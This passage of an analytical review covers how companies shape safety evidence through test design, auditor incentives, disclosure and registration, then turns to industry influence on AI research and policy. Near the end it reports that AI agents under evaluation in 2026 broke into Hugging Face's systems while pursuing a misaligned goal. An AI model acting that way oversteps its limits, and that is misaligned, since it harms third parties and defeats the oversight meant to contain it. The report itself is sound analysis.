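They believe that their model, together with the historical record, gives strong reason to think selective sharing helped delay action on smoking. The model makes that explanation more plausible, but it does not show how much of the delay selective sharing caused. As they acknowledge, smoking was also deeply embedded in American culture, and tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money.

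### Choosing the test

Even if a company must publish every result and officials know exactly how it did each test, the company can still benefit from choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the outcome honestly to a judge. Only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor can get a rational judge to convict 60 percent of all defendants.

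The same numbers apply to product safety. Suppose that 30 of every 100 products are safe, and that a regulator approves any product at least 50 percent likely to be safe. The regulator rejects every product if it has no test, and approves the 30 safe ones if it has a perfect test.

The company can get more products approved with a less accurate test, one that passes all 30 safe products and as many unsafe ones as the regulator will tolerate. If 30 of the 70 unsafe products (about 43 percent) also pass, exactly half of the 60 passing products are safe, so the regulator approves all 60. The other 40 products fail, and the regulator knows that they are all unsafe.

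A company could design such a test without trickery. Suppose 40 of the unsafe products cause harm within a month and the other 30 only after several years. A well-run one-month trial would pass the 30 safe products and the 30 slow-acting unsafe ones.

Under this standard, no test can get more than 60 percent of products approved. Approved products must be at least 50 percent likely to be safe on average, so approving 61 of 100 products would require at least 30.5 safe ones, and only 30 are safe. In general, the highest possible approval rate is the share of products that are safe divided by the probability of safety that the regulator requires.

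If the regulator demands a 90 percent probability of safety, the 30 safe products must make up 90 percent of those approved. The regulator therefore approves about 33.3 products, or one third of the total (0.30 ÷ 0.90), of which 3.3 are unsafe. The company now needs a test that passes fewer than 5 percent of the unsafe products.

| Probability of safety the regulator demands | Products approved, of 100 | Unsafe products approved | Share of approved products that are unsafe |
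|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | One half |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | One quarter |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | One tenth |

Under the 50 percent standard, the regulator is right about 70 of the 100 products, approving 30 safe ones and rejecting 40 unsafe ones. It would also be right about 70 if it rejected everything without a test. Under the 90 percent standard, it is right about roughly 97. A regulator that would be satisfied with a 50 percent probability can therefore gain by committing in advance to a stricter standard, because the company then has to choose a more informative test.

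The calculation assumes that some test can show a product is at least 90 percent likely to be safe. If the best available test can only show 85 percent, the standard keeps all 30 safe products off the market. A regulator might then do better to design the test itself, or at least to specify how long it must last and which harms it must check for.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume the company and the regulator start with the same information, and that the company cannot distort the result. A company that already knew its product was safe might choose a harder test to prove it, which would make a rival's easy test look suspicious. If the regulator knows which test the company ran and can verify anything it reports, the company gains nothing by hiding results, because the regulator can treat silence as a sign of failure. But the company can benefit from hiding results if the regulator doesn't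 know the test took place.

The assumptions fit some industries better than others. Philip Morris published little of its Cologne laboratory's work on second-hand smoke, so it is doubtful that they fit tobacco companies' studies of smoking. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that they roughly do, because suppressing a commissioned study may harm the company. Drug trials fit better, because companies must submit the design to the FDA in advance. But the agency usually has some independent knowledge of similar drugs, which limits what a company can gain from a weak test.

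### When a bad product is worth testing

The models so far assume that companies do not know in advance whether their products are safe. The economist Aleksey Tetenov modeled companies that do know. In his model, a company will pay to test a product it knows to be useless or harmful if the chance of passing, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the test.

Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval would bring in $500 million. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing, the trial would return $25 million on average, so the company would lose money by running it. If the chance is 15 percent, the average return is $75 million, and the trial is profitable. The break-even chance is 10 percent, which is the $50 million cost divided by the $500 million from approval.

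Now suppose the drug would earn $2 billion. The 5 percent test no longer deters the company, because the average return has risen to $100 million. To make the trial unprofitable, the regulator must cut a useless drug's chance of passing to below 2.5 percent. More profitable products therefore need stricter tests, even when they are no more dangerous.

Deterring companies from testing bad ideas matters because the supply of bad ideas may be almost unlimited. Suppose companies have 1,000 useless drugs and 50 good ones, and a test passes 5 percent of the useless drugs and 80 percent of the good ones. If companies test everything, the regulator approves 50 useless drugs and 40 good ones. If the cost of testing deters companies from submitting the useless drugs, the regulator approves only the 40 good ones. A doctor's confidence in an approved drug should therefore depend partly on which drugs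 companies thought were worth submitting.

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) put the break-even chance for an average late-stage drug trial at around 15 percent. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) sets out the calculation, which divides an average trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million. Tetenov used average research spending per approved drug as the profit figure because an earlier analysis had found the two about equal. The best-selling tenth of drugs had 5.5 times the average sales, which lowers the break-even chance for them to 2.7 percent.

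By these figures, a single test that passed 5 percent of useless drugs would deter a company with an average drug but not one with a potential bestseller. The estimate for bestsellers may be too strict, because a useless drug might stop selling once doctors noticed it did not work.

In the model, the regulator announces its rule in advance and knows the cost of the trial and the potential profit. The company cares only about average returns, not risk or reputation. A real company may also be unsure whether its product works, and the result can then fail if success would be exceptionally profitable. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, gives an example in which a product has a 90 percent chance of being harmful and a 10 percent chance of being very good. The company would earn ten times as much from a very good product as from a useless one, so it pays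 for the trial, even though the regulator should expect the product to do more harm than good.

Repeated trials do not undermine deterrence if the company has to pay the full cost each time, because each trial still loses money on average. Extra chances at approval do undermine deterrence when they cost little. If the company in the first example measured five unrelated outcomes in its $50 million trial and could win approval with any one of them, a useless drug's chance of passing would rise from 5 percent to about 23 percent, and the average return would be about $113 million. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show that regulators should demand stronger evidence when companies can test extra hypotheses at little extra cost, but that no correction is needed when costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

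This would be a particular problem for rules that required AI developers to pass automated safety tests. A developer can often adjust a model and rerun the test for far less than a clinical trial costs. The regulator would need to count the attempts, limit them or use new questions each time.

Regulators can also make bad products unprofitable without raising the pass mark. They could require larger and more expensive trials, or impose penalties when a product later turns out to be harmful. But larger trials may discourage companies from testing good products with small markets, such as treatments for rare diseases.

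A stricter pass mark has a similar drawback, because more good products fail. Tetenov shows that a regulator who expects some potential products to be good should accept a slightly easier test, even though a few companies will then submit bad ones. Regulators will struggle to judge how much easier to make the test, because they never see the products that the existing rules have deterred.

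## Experiments and before-and-after studies of audits, disclosure and registration

The economic models predict that companies will behave differently if a regulator changes what is profitable. Researchers have tested a few such changes on real companies. In the most thorough test, four economists and the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat changed how factory auditors got their work and pay.

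### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 factories. In response to complaints that inspections were failing, the state's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute in 1996 to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

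The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

But judging by the prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). The regulator's staff thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

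Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that they found to be eligible for audits. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
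2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

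Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

| | Old system: auditors | Old system: repeat readings | New system: auditors | New system: repeat readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates in smoke between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
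| All pollutants: readings within the limit | about 85% | 56% | about 67% | about 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, while the repeat readings were spread widely on both sides of it. This ruled out the innocent explanation that factories had cleaned up only as much as the law required. Auditors also overstated pollution at some very clean factories, perhaps because making up an unremarkable figure cost less than measuring.

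For all pollutants combined, the gap between the compliance rate auditors reported and the actual rate fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories where they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

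About six months after the last audit, the researchers arranged a separate pollution survey that included factories that had never filed an audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. This is a bigger change than it may sound, because pollution varied enormously between factories. For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

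Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The original article found no clear effect on air pollution, although *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, describes a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed either, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest audits, because their owners could expect the regulator to act on the results. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit.

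The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed, or whether a cheaper version would have worked. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they thought some changes would fail alone. An auditor who received a higher fee but no checks could keep the extra money and continue inventing numbers. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because factories would still choose whom to hire.

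The accuracy bonuses started a year after the other changes, which provides some weaker evidence about their separate effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when the bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time.

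Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the effects might fade over time, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with the auditors.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks across the state, according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial. Factories there still pay for their audits, but software picks the auditor and the fee does not depend on the result. The trial did not test these rules with factories paying, but the rules remove the factory's power to reward a lenient auditor, which was probably a more important problem than the source of the money.

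India's national rules are less clear. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require random assignment, but the auditor duties they list also include audits assigned by a project's owner. They forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the companies they audit, and leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. It also reports that nearly half the posts at India's state pollution boards are vacant and that the boards have limited power to punish offenders. Even accurate audits may therefore have less effect than they did in Gujarat.

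### Who pays for bond ratings

A change at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) provides a natural experiment that isolates the effect of who pays for a rating. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Between those dates, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. Investors want to know a bond's risks before buying it, while issuers want a high rating so that they can borrow cheaply.

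*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A recession or a change in the quality of bonds should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it would not easily explain why S&P's rose relative to Moody's.

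S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. If S&P had merely decided that its old standards were too strict, its ratings should have risen more evenly. But the comparison with Moody's can't show which set of ratings was more accurate, and it covers only one agency's switch.

Credit ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules often make it cheaper for institutions to hold highly rated bonds, so an investor looking for high returns may also want a generous rating. By contrast, the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat trial had no stake in whether a factory passed.

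### Disclosing a conflict of interest

A regulator who cannot remove a conflict of interest can require people to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects the person receiving advice. Volunteers guessed how much money was in jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view suggested a figure to each volunteer. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and the researchers disclosed this incentive to only some of the volunteers.

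Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to push the guess up suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. Disclosure made the volunteers more sceptical, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess was about $17 when the conflict was hidden and about $18 when it was disclosed, so disclosure made their guesses less accurate.

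Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Some may have expected the listener to discount the advice and raised their figure to compensate. Others may have felt morally free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found evidence for both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. They also found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice.

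These advisers were strangers with nothing to lose if caught exaggerating. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied coin-jar advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of those studies made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. A company toxicologist who interprets an ambiguous result in the company's favor may be sincere, and a reader looking for deliberate lies could miss the bias.

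In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 269 internal medicine specialists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or did not mention funding.

The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But they trusted a trial less if a company had funded it, however rigorous it was. They trusted NIH-funded trials most, according to NEJM Clinician. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors would ignore sound research, and argued that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

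The Cochrane reviewers concluded, however, that standard ratings of rigour miss part of the bias in company-sponsored trials, so some extra doubt is justified. The experiment does not show whether the doctors doubted the right amount, because a fictitious drug has no real effect to compare their judgments with.

According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the participants also knew what the study was about. This may have made them pay more attention to funding than usual. Two later experiments hid their purpose from the doctors, and neither found a clear effect.

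Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials. The doctors' confidence in the conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.4 points lower when the summary disclosed both the funding and the authors' conflicts of interest than when it disclosed neither. Chance could easily explain this difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

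In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) had Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.6 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.8 when it did not. Yet when asked directly whether drug companies can influence results, their agreement averaged 8 out of 10. Apparently they knew about the problem in general but did not apply that knowledge to the summary.

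In the coin-jar experiment, people discounted biased advice too little. In the American experiment, doctors may have discounted good trials too much, and in the French and Dutch experiments they barely reacted. A regulator therefore cannot assume that readers will correct for a disclosed conflict of interest by the right amount.

### Registering heart trials in advance

Registration requires researchers to commit themselves before they see the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry, opened in 2000, and registration became a requirement for such trials. Researchers had registered every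 trial published from then on, but none of the earlier ones in advance.

| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Kaplan and Irvin think registration is a likely reason for the drop, because it stops researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have looked successful.

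The change may have other explanations. By 2000 many heart patients were already taking effective drugs, which left less room for a new one to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had compared treatments with tougher alternatives than a placebo, or had less industry funding, and neither explained the change. But they had no comparison group of similar trials from the same years that did not have to register.

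A public agency funded all 55 trials, so the result provides little direct evidence about company sponsors, though it suggests that researchers without a product to sell can also benefit from choosing outcomes late. The improvements in psychiatric drug trials after journals began requiring registration are more relevant to company sponsors, but other reforms happened around the same time.

### Strength of the evidence and its relevance to other industries

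The Gujarat reforms have the strongest evidence, because the researchers randomly chose which factories got them and measured pollution as well as paperwork. The evidence on how bond ratings depend on who pays for them is somewhat weaker because nobody randomised S&P's switch, though Moody's ratings of the same bonds provide a good comparison. The case for registration is weaker still because it relies on before-and-after comparisons, although the antidepressant files show the kind of outcome switching that registration should expose. I would rank disclosure last, despite several randomised experiments, because their results conflict and most of them measured reactions to coin jars or made-up drugs.

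All four remedies would face different conditions in frontier AI, which has few developers, few people qualified to check their work, and a lot of secret data.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. An auditor who annoyed one factory could still get work at others. An AI evaluator who annoyed one of a handful of developers might lose much of its market, and choosing randomly between two or three evaluators would not change much. An outside authority could still make the assignments, so that a developer could not dismiss a critical evaluator. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a client. They also think auditors may guard their reputations more carefully when there are few of them, but recent American experience suggests that concern for reputation is not enough without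 regulatory oversight.

Repeat checks are harder to arrange when experts are scarce. The engineering colleges that repeated readings in Gujarat never competed for the factories' business, but in a small field the second evaluator may be a rival or former colleague of the first. Whether an AI model would help a novice build a weapon is also partly a matter of judgement, unlike a chimney reading, which a second team can repeat and compare. A bonus for matching the second evaluator might therefore just reward conventional opinions. Repeat checks would suit automated tests better than overall assessments of risk.

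Secrecy is a more basic obstacle. The colleges could collect their own samples of smoke and wastewater, but an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model unless the law provides access. When a government body assigns an audit, India's 2025 rules give the auditor the right to enter the site, take samples and see relevant documents.

The bond-rating result is more relevant to an industry with few firms, because it shows that payment can affect ratings even when a couple of large agencies dominate. But a rating agency's mistakes eventually become visible when borrowers fail to repay, whereas an evaluator who overlooks a dangerous ability in an AI model may never find out, or find out only after an accident.

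Registration needs fewer experts, and a company could file its test plans confidentially with a regulator. Somebody would still have to compare the plans with the results. Registration would work best for large, occasional studies, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, and less well for tests that developers run every day.

Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort, but it adds little when readers already know about the conflict. Readers of a system card know that the developer wrote it. They are less likely to know whether an outside evaluator owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there, so disclosure rules would be more useful for evaluators. Even then, readers would need some independent evidence to judge how far to discount the evaluator's conclusions, and secrecy makes that evidence hard to get.

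## Evidence of industry influence on AI research and AI policy

Researchers have studied industry influence on social media research in more detail than influence on AI research. The two fields overlap, because Meta, Google and Microsoft own social networks and develop AI. In both fields, outside researchers depend on companies for access to what they want to study.

### Research on social media

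*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reviews how technology companies can shape the evidence about their products. It relies on selected examples, so it can show that such influence has occurred but not how often.

One example is the statistical tests in Meta's research. The company's researchers used a lenient 10 percent threshold for statistical significance in a 2010 study of well-being and the conventional 5 percent in a 2012 study of voter turnout. When Meta and academic collaborators studied possible harms around the 2020 US election, they kept the 5 percent threshold but also corrected for the number of outcomes tested. That correction is justified because the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance.

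In one of the election experiments, support for Donald Trump was 2.6 percent lower among people who stopped using the platform before the vote, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Whether that difference counts as a real effect depends on the statistical test used.

| Standard | Figure to compare with the threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, uncorrected (used for well-being) | 1.5 percent | Significant |
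| 5 percent, uncorrected (used for turnout) | 1.5 percent | Significant |
| 5 percent, corrected (used for the 2020 election) | 7.6 percent | Not significant |

Even the corrected figure would have passed the 10 percent test. The platform therefore changed how people voted by the standards Meta's researchers had applied to benefits, but not by the standard they had applied to harms.

The difference in tests may have an innocent explanation. More than a decade separates the well-being study from the election results, different people did the work, and social scientists became much stricter about multiple tests in the meantime. The example shows that the choice of test can decide the conclusion, so readers who compare only the conclusions will be misled, whatever the reason for the choice. It doesn't show that anyone at Meta chose a test to reach a particular conclusion.

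The election project had published its plans in advance and cited them as assurance that it "didn't hide any of the results". But Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which reduced the amount of such content on its platforms. They compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. The published articles did not mention the measures, so reviewers and editors could not take them into account.

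The comparison is a little unfair to the experiments. One of them randomly assigned users to Facebook's usual feed or a chronological one, so it was still a fair test of the two feeds as they worked in those months. But most readers wanted to know about the feed in ordinary times, and the experiment is weaker evidence about that than it appeared to be. Meta also had to approve every experimental design, an arrangement that the project's independent observer called "independence by permission".

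Company data can be flawed even when nobody intends to mislead. Academics in an earlier data-sharing programme, Social Science One, waited almost two years for data from Facebook. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that the omission was deliberate.

Some of the same researchers then measured how common ties to industry are. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors with ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. A tie meant that the company had employed or funded the author, or that the author had worked with its staff, within the three to five years covered by the journals' disclosure rules.

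Forty-nine percent of the articles had at least one such author, but only 20 percent disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the rules covered. Just over a third of the articles with an academic editor had gone to an editor with a tie. Overall, 66 percent of articles had an author or editor with a tie. The researchers estimated that this figure would be about 80 percent if anonymous reviewers were included, but they based that estimate on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named and may not be typical.

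These figures could overstate industry influence, since a tie could be as slight as one earlier paper with a Microsoft employee, which few people would expect to sway anyone. They could also leave out much of the funding. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

In the same count, industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms behave. Companies would presumably prefer the first topic, because it puts the responsibility on users. This pattern is consistent with industrial selection, but it may also arise because researchers who run experiments on users need a company's help more often. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that industry money redirected the field.

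### Funding and citations in AI research

Articles with industry ties attracted about twice as much social media attention as other articles. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in citations to AI papers. The study analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, along with 1.8 million citations in those papers and 2.3 million to them. It identified each paper's funders mainly from its acknowledgements.

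| Funding, 2018–2022 | Share of papers | Share of these that were highly cited |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10% | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 51% | 4% |
| None acknowledged | 39% | 2% |

Industry's share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent in 2022, perhaps because companies were publishing more through their own channels. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work and favoured other industry-funded papers, but only by about 2 percent.

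The 10 percent figure understates the role of companies. Staff who write a paper on their employer's time may have no grant to acknowledge, so counting authors' employers gives higher numbers. The data also stop in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release.

High citation counts are not evidence of biased findings. Companies can pay for experiments that universities can't afford, they may fund researchers who are already prominent, and scientists also cite methods because they work. Citation counts do show whose work the field builds on, which matters if companies neglect certain questions. Detecting bias would require comparing how industry-funded and other researchers answer the same question, as Oostrom did for pairs of drugs. For example, a team with industry funding and a team without it could run the same safety test on the same model.

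Companies can also object to research by their own staff. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, for refusing to retract a paper she co-wrote on the problems of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Google described her departure as a resignation.

### Industry influence on AI policy

Much lobbying happens in private, so researchers often have to study it by asking the people involved. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

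| Channel of influence | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding it | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda by persuading officials that rules would let China win, or by defining safety in terms of measures they already meet. A former congressional staffer said that companies also steer the discussion into technical detail, where they know far more than the officials. The staffer added that companies support academics who already agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view"; this is another case of industrial selection, here in policy research.

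Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI met this definition, although many worried about how much influence industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three raised the popular theory that large companies want heavy regulation to keep out smaller rivals, and one of them thought the theory made no sense for models that cost a billion dollars to train.

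The interviews give an early account, from before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. They also record opinions, so the fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that these experts consider it important, but not that companies use it more than other methods or that it works.

For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, then searched 100 news articles for examples and found 249. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge. Reuters published 75 of the articles around the time of the international AI summits of 2023 to 2025 and the negotiations over the EU's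 AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had built in a private forum.

Influence over debate and evasion of the law were the most common categories. Almost half of the articles also contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15 percent) and appeals to the national interest.

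How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on which articles the researchers read. They found lobbying in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Reuters reporters mostly cover events, and they seldom report quiet meetings with officials. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped the examples they could not agree on.

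Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs, and that their results "do not speak to potential correlations or causal effects" on regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their list of mechanisms could help investigators decide what to look for, but it can't support that conclusion alone. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, many of the 249 examples would be attempts at influence, and someone would still have to show that each attempt changed a policy for the worse.

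### Whether AI companies understate or overstate danger

Critics often compare the AI industry with the tobacco industry, but they disagree about how AI companies are behaving like cigarette makers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect AI companies to follow the familiar pattern of burying inconvenient research, publicising benefits and questioning the evidence of harm until regulators lose interest. The complaints in the news reports about red tape and stifled innovation fit this account, as do the interviewees' fears of weak rules.

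Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an April 2026 article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that AI companies do almost the reverse of what cigarette makers did. Cigarette makers asked for more research into a harm that was already visible. AI executives, in this account, talk up a future catastrophe so that politicians will pay less attention to present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and will believe that only the companies can control what they have built. Kayser-Bril accepts that technology companies still use doubt to defend other products. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their platforms for addiction.

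Kayser-Bril's case rests mainly on the order of events. US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training new models, but none of the executives who signed the call paused training. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May, and praised the industry's voluntary rules. Some months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

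That sequence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. AI improved a great deal between 2021 and 2023, which would have changed the list of risks regardless of what executives said. Many academics with no AI company to protect, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also signed the May 2023 warning. Contrary to Kayser-Bril's suggestion, the warnings do not rest only on science fiction. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A United Nations scientific panel concluded that the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN, 2026). The panel also blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control.

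On a more charitable view, companies that warn about their own products are being honest against their own interest, and such admissions are usually credible. Kayser-Bril observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, and he takes the contrast as a sign of the AI companies' cunning. It could equally be a sign that the AI companies mean what they say, since an industry that fears regulation would normally keep quiet.

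A warning may do a company little harm, because investors can also take "Our product could end civilisation" as a sign that the product is powerful. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues gave several reasons why a company might support regulation. One thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Others said that a company may want to embarrass a competitor, or to turn its existing practices into law so that rivals have to bear the cost. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

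These accounts predict different things, so better evidence could separate them.

| Evidence | If companies are sowing doubt | If companies are diverting attention | If companies are warning honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates of danger | Higher than the public ones | Lower than the public ones for distant dangers | About the same as the public ones |
| Private lobbying | Against most binding rules | Against rules on present harms | For binding rules on the dangers they warn about |
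| Unfavourable test results | Withheld | Withheld if they concern present harms | Published as readily as favourable ones |
| A product that fails the company's own tests | Released anyway | Released anyway | Delayed or restricted, even at a large cost |

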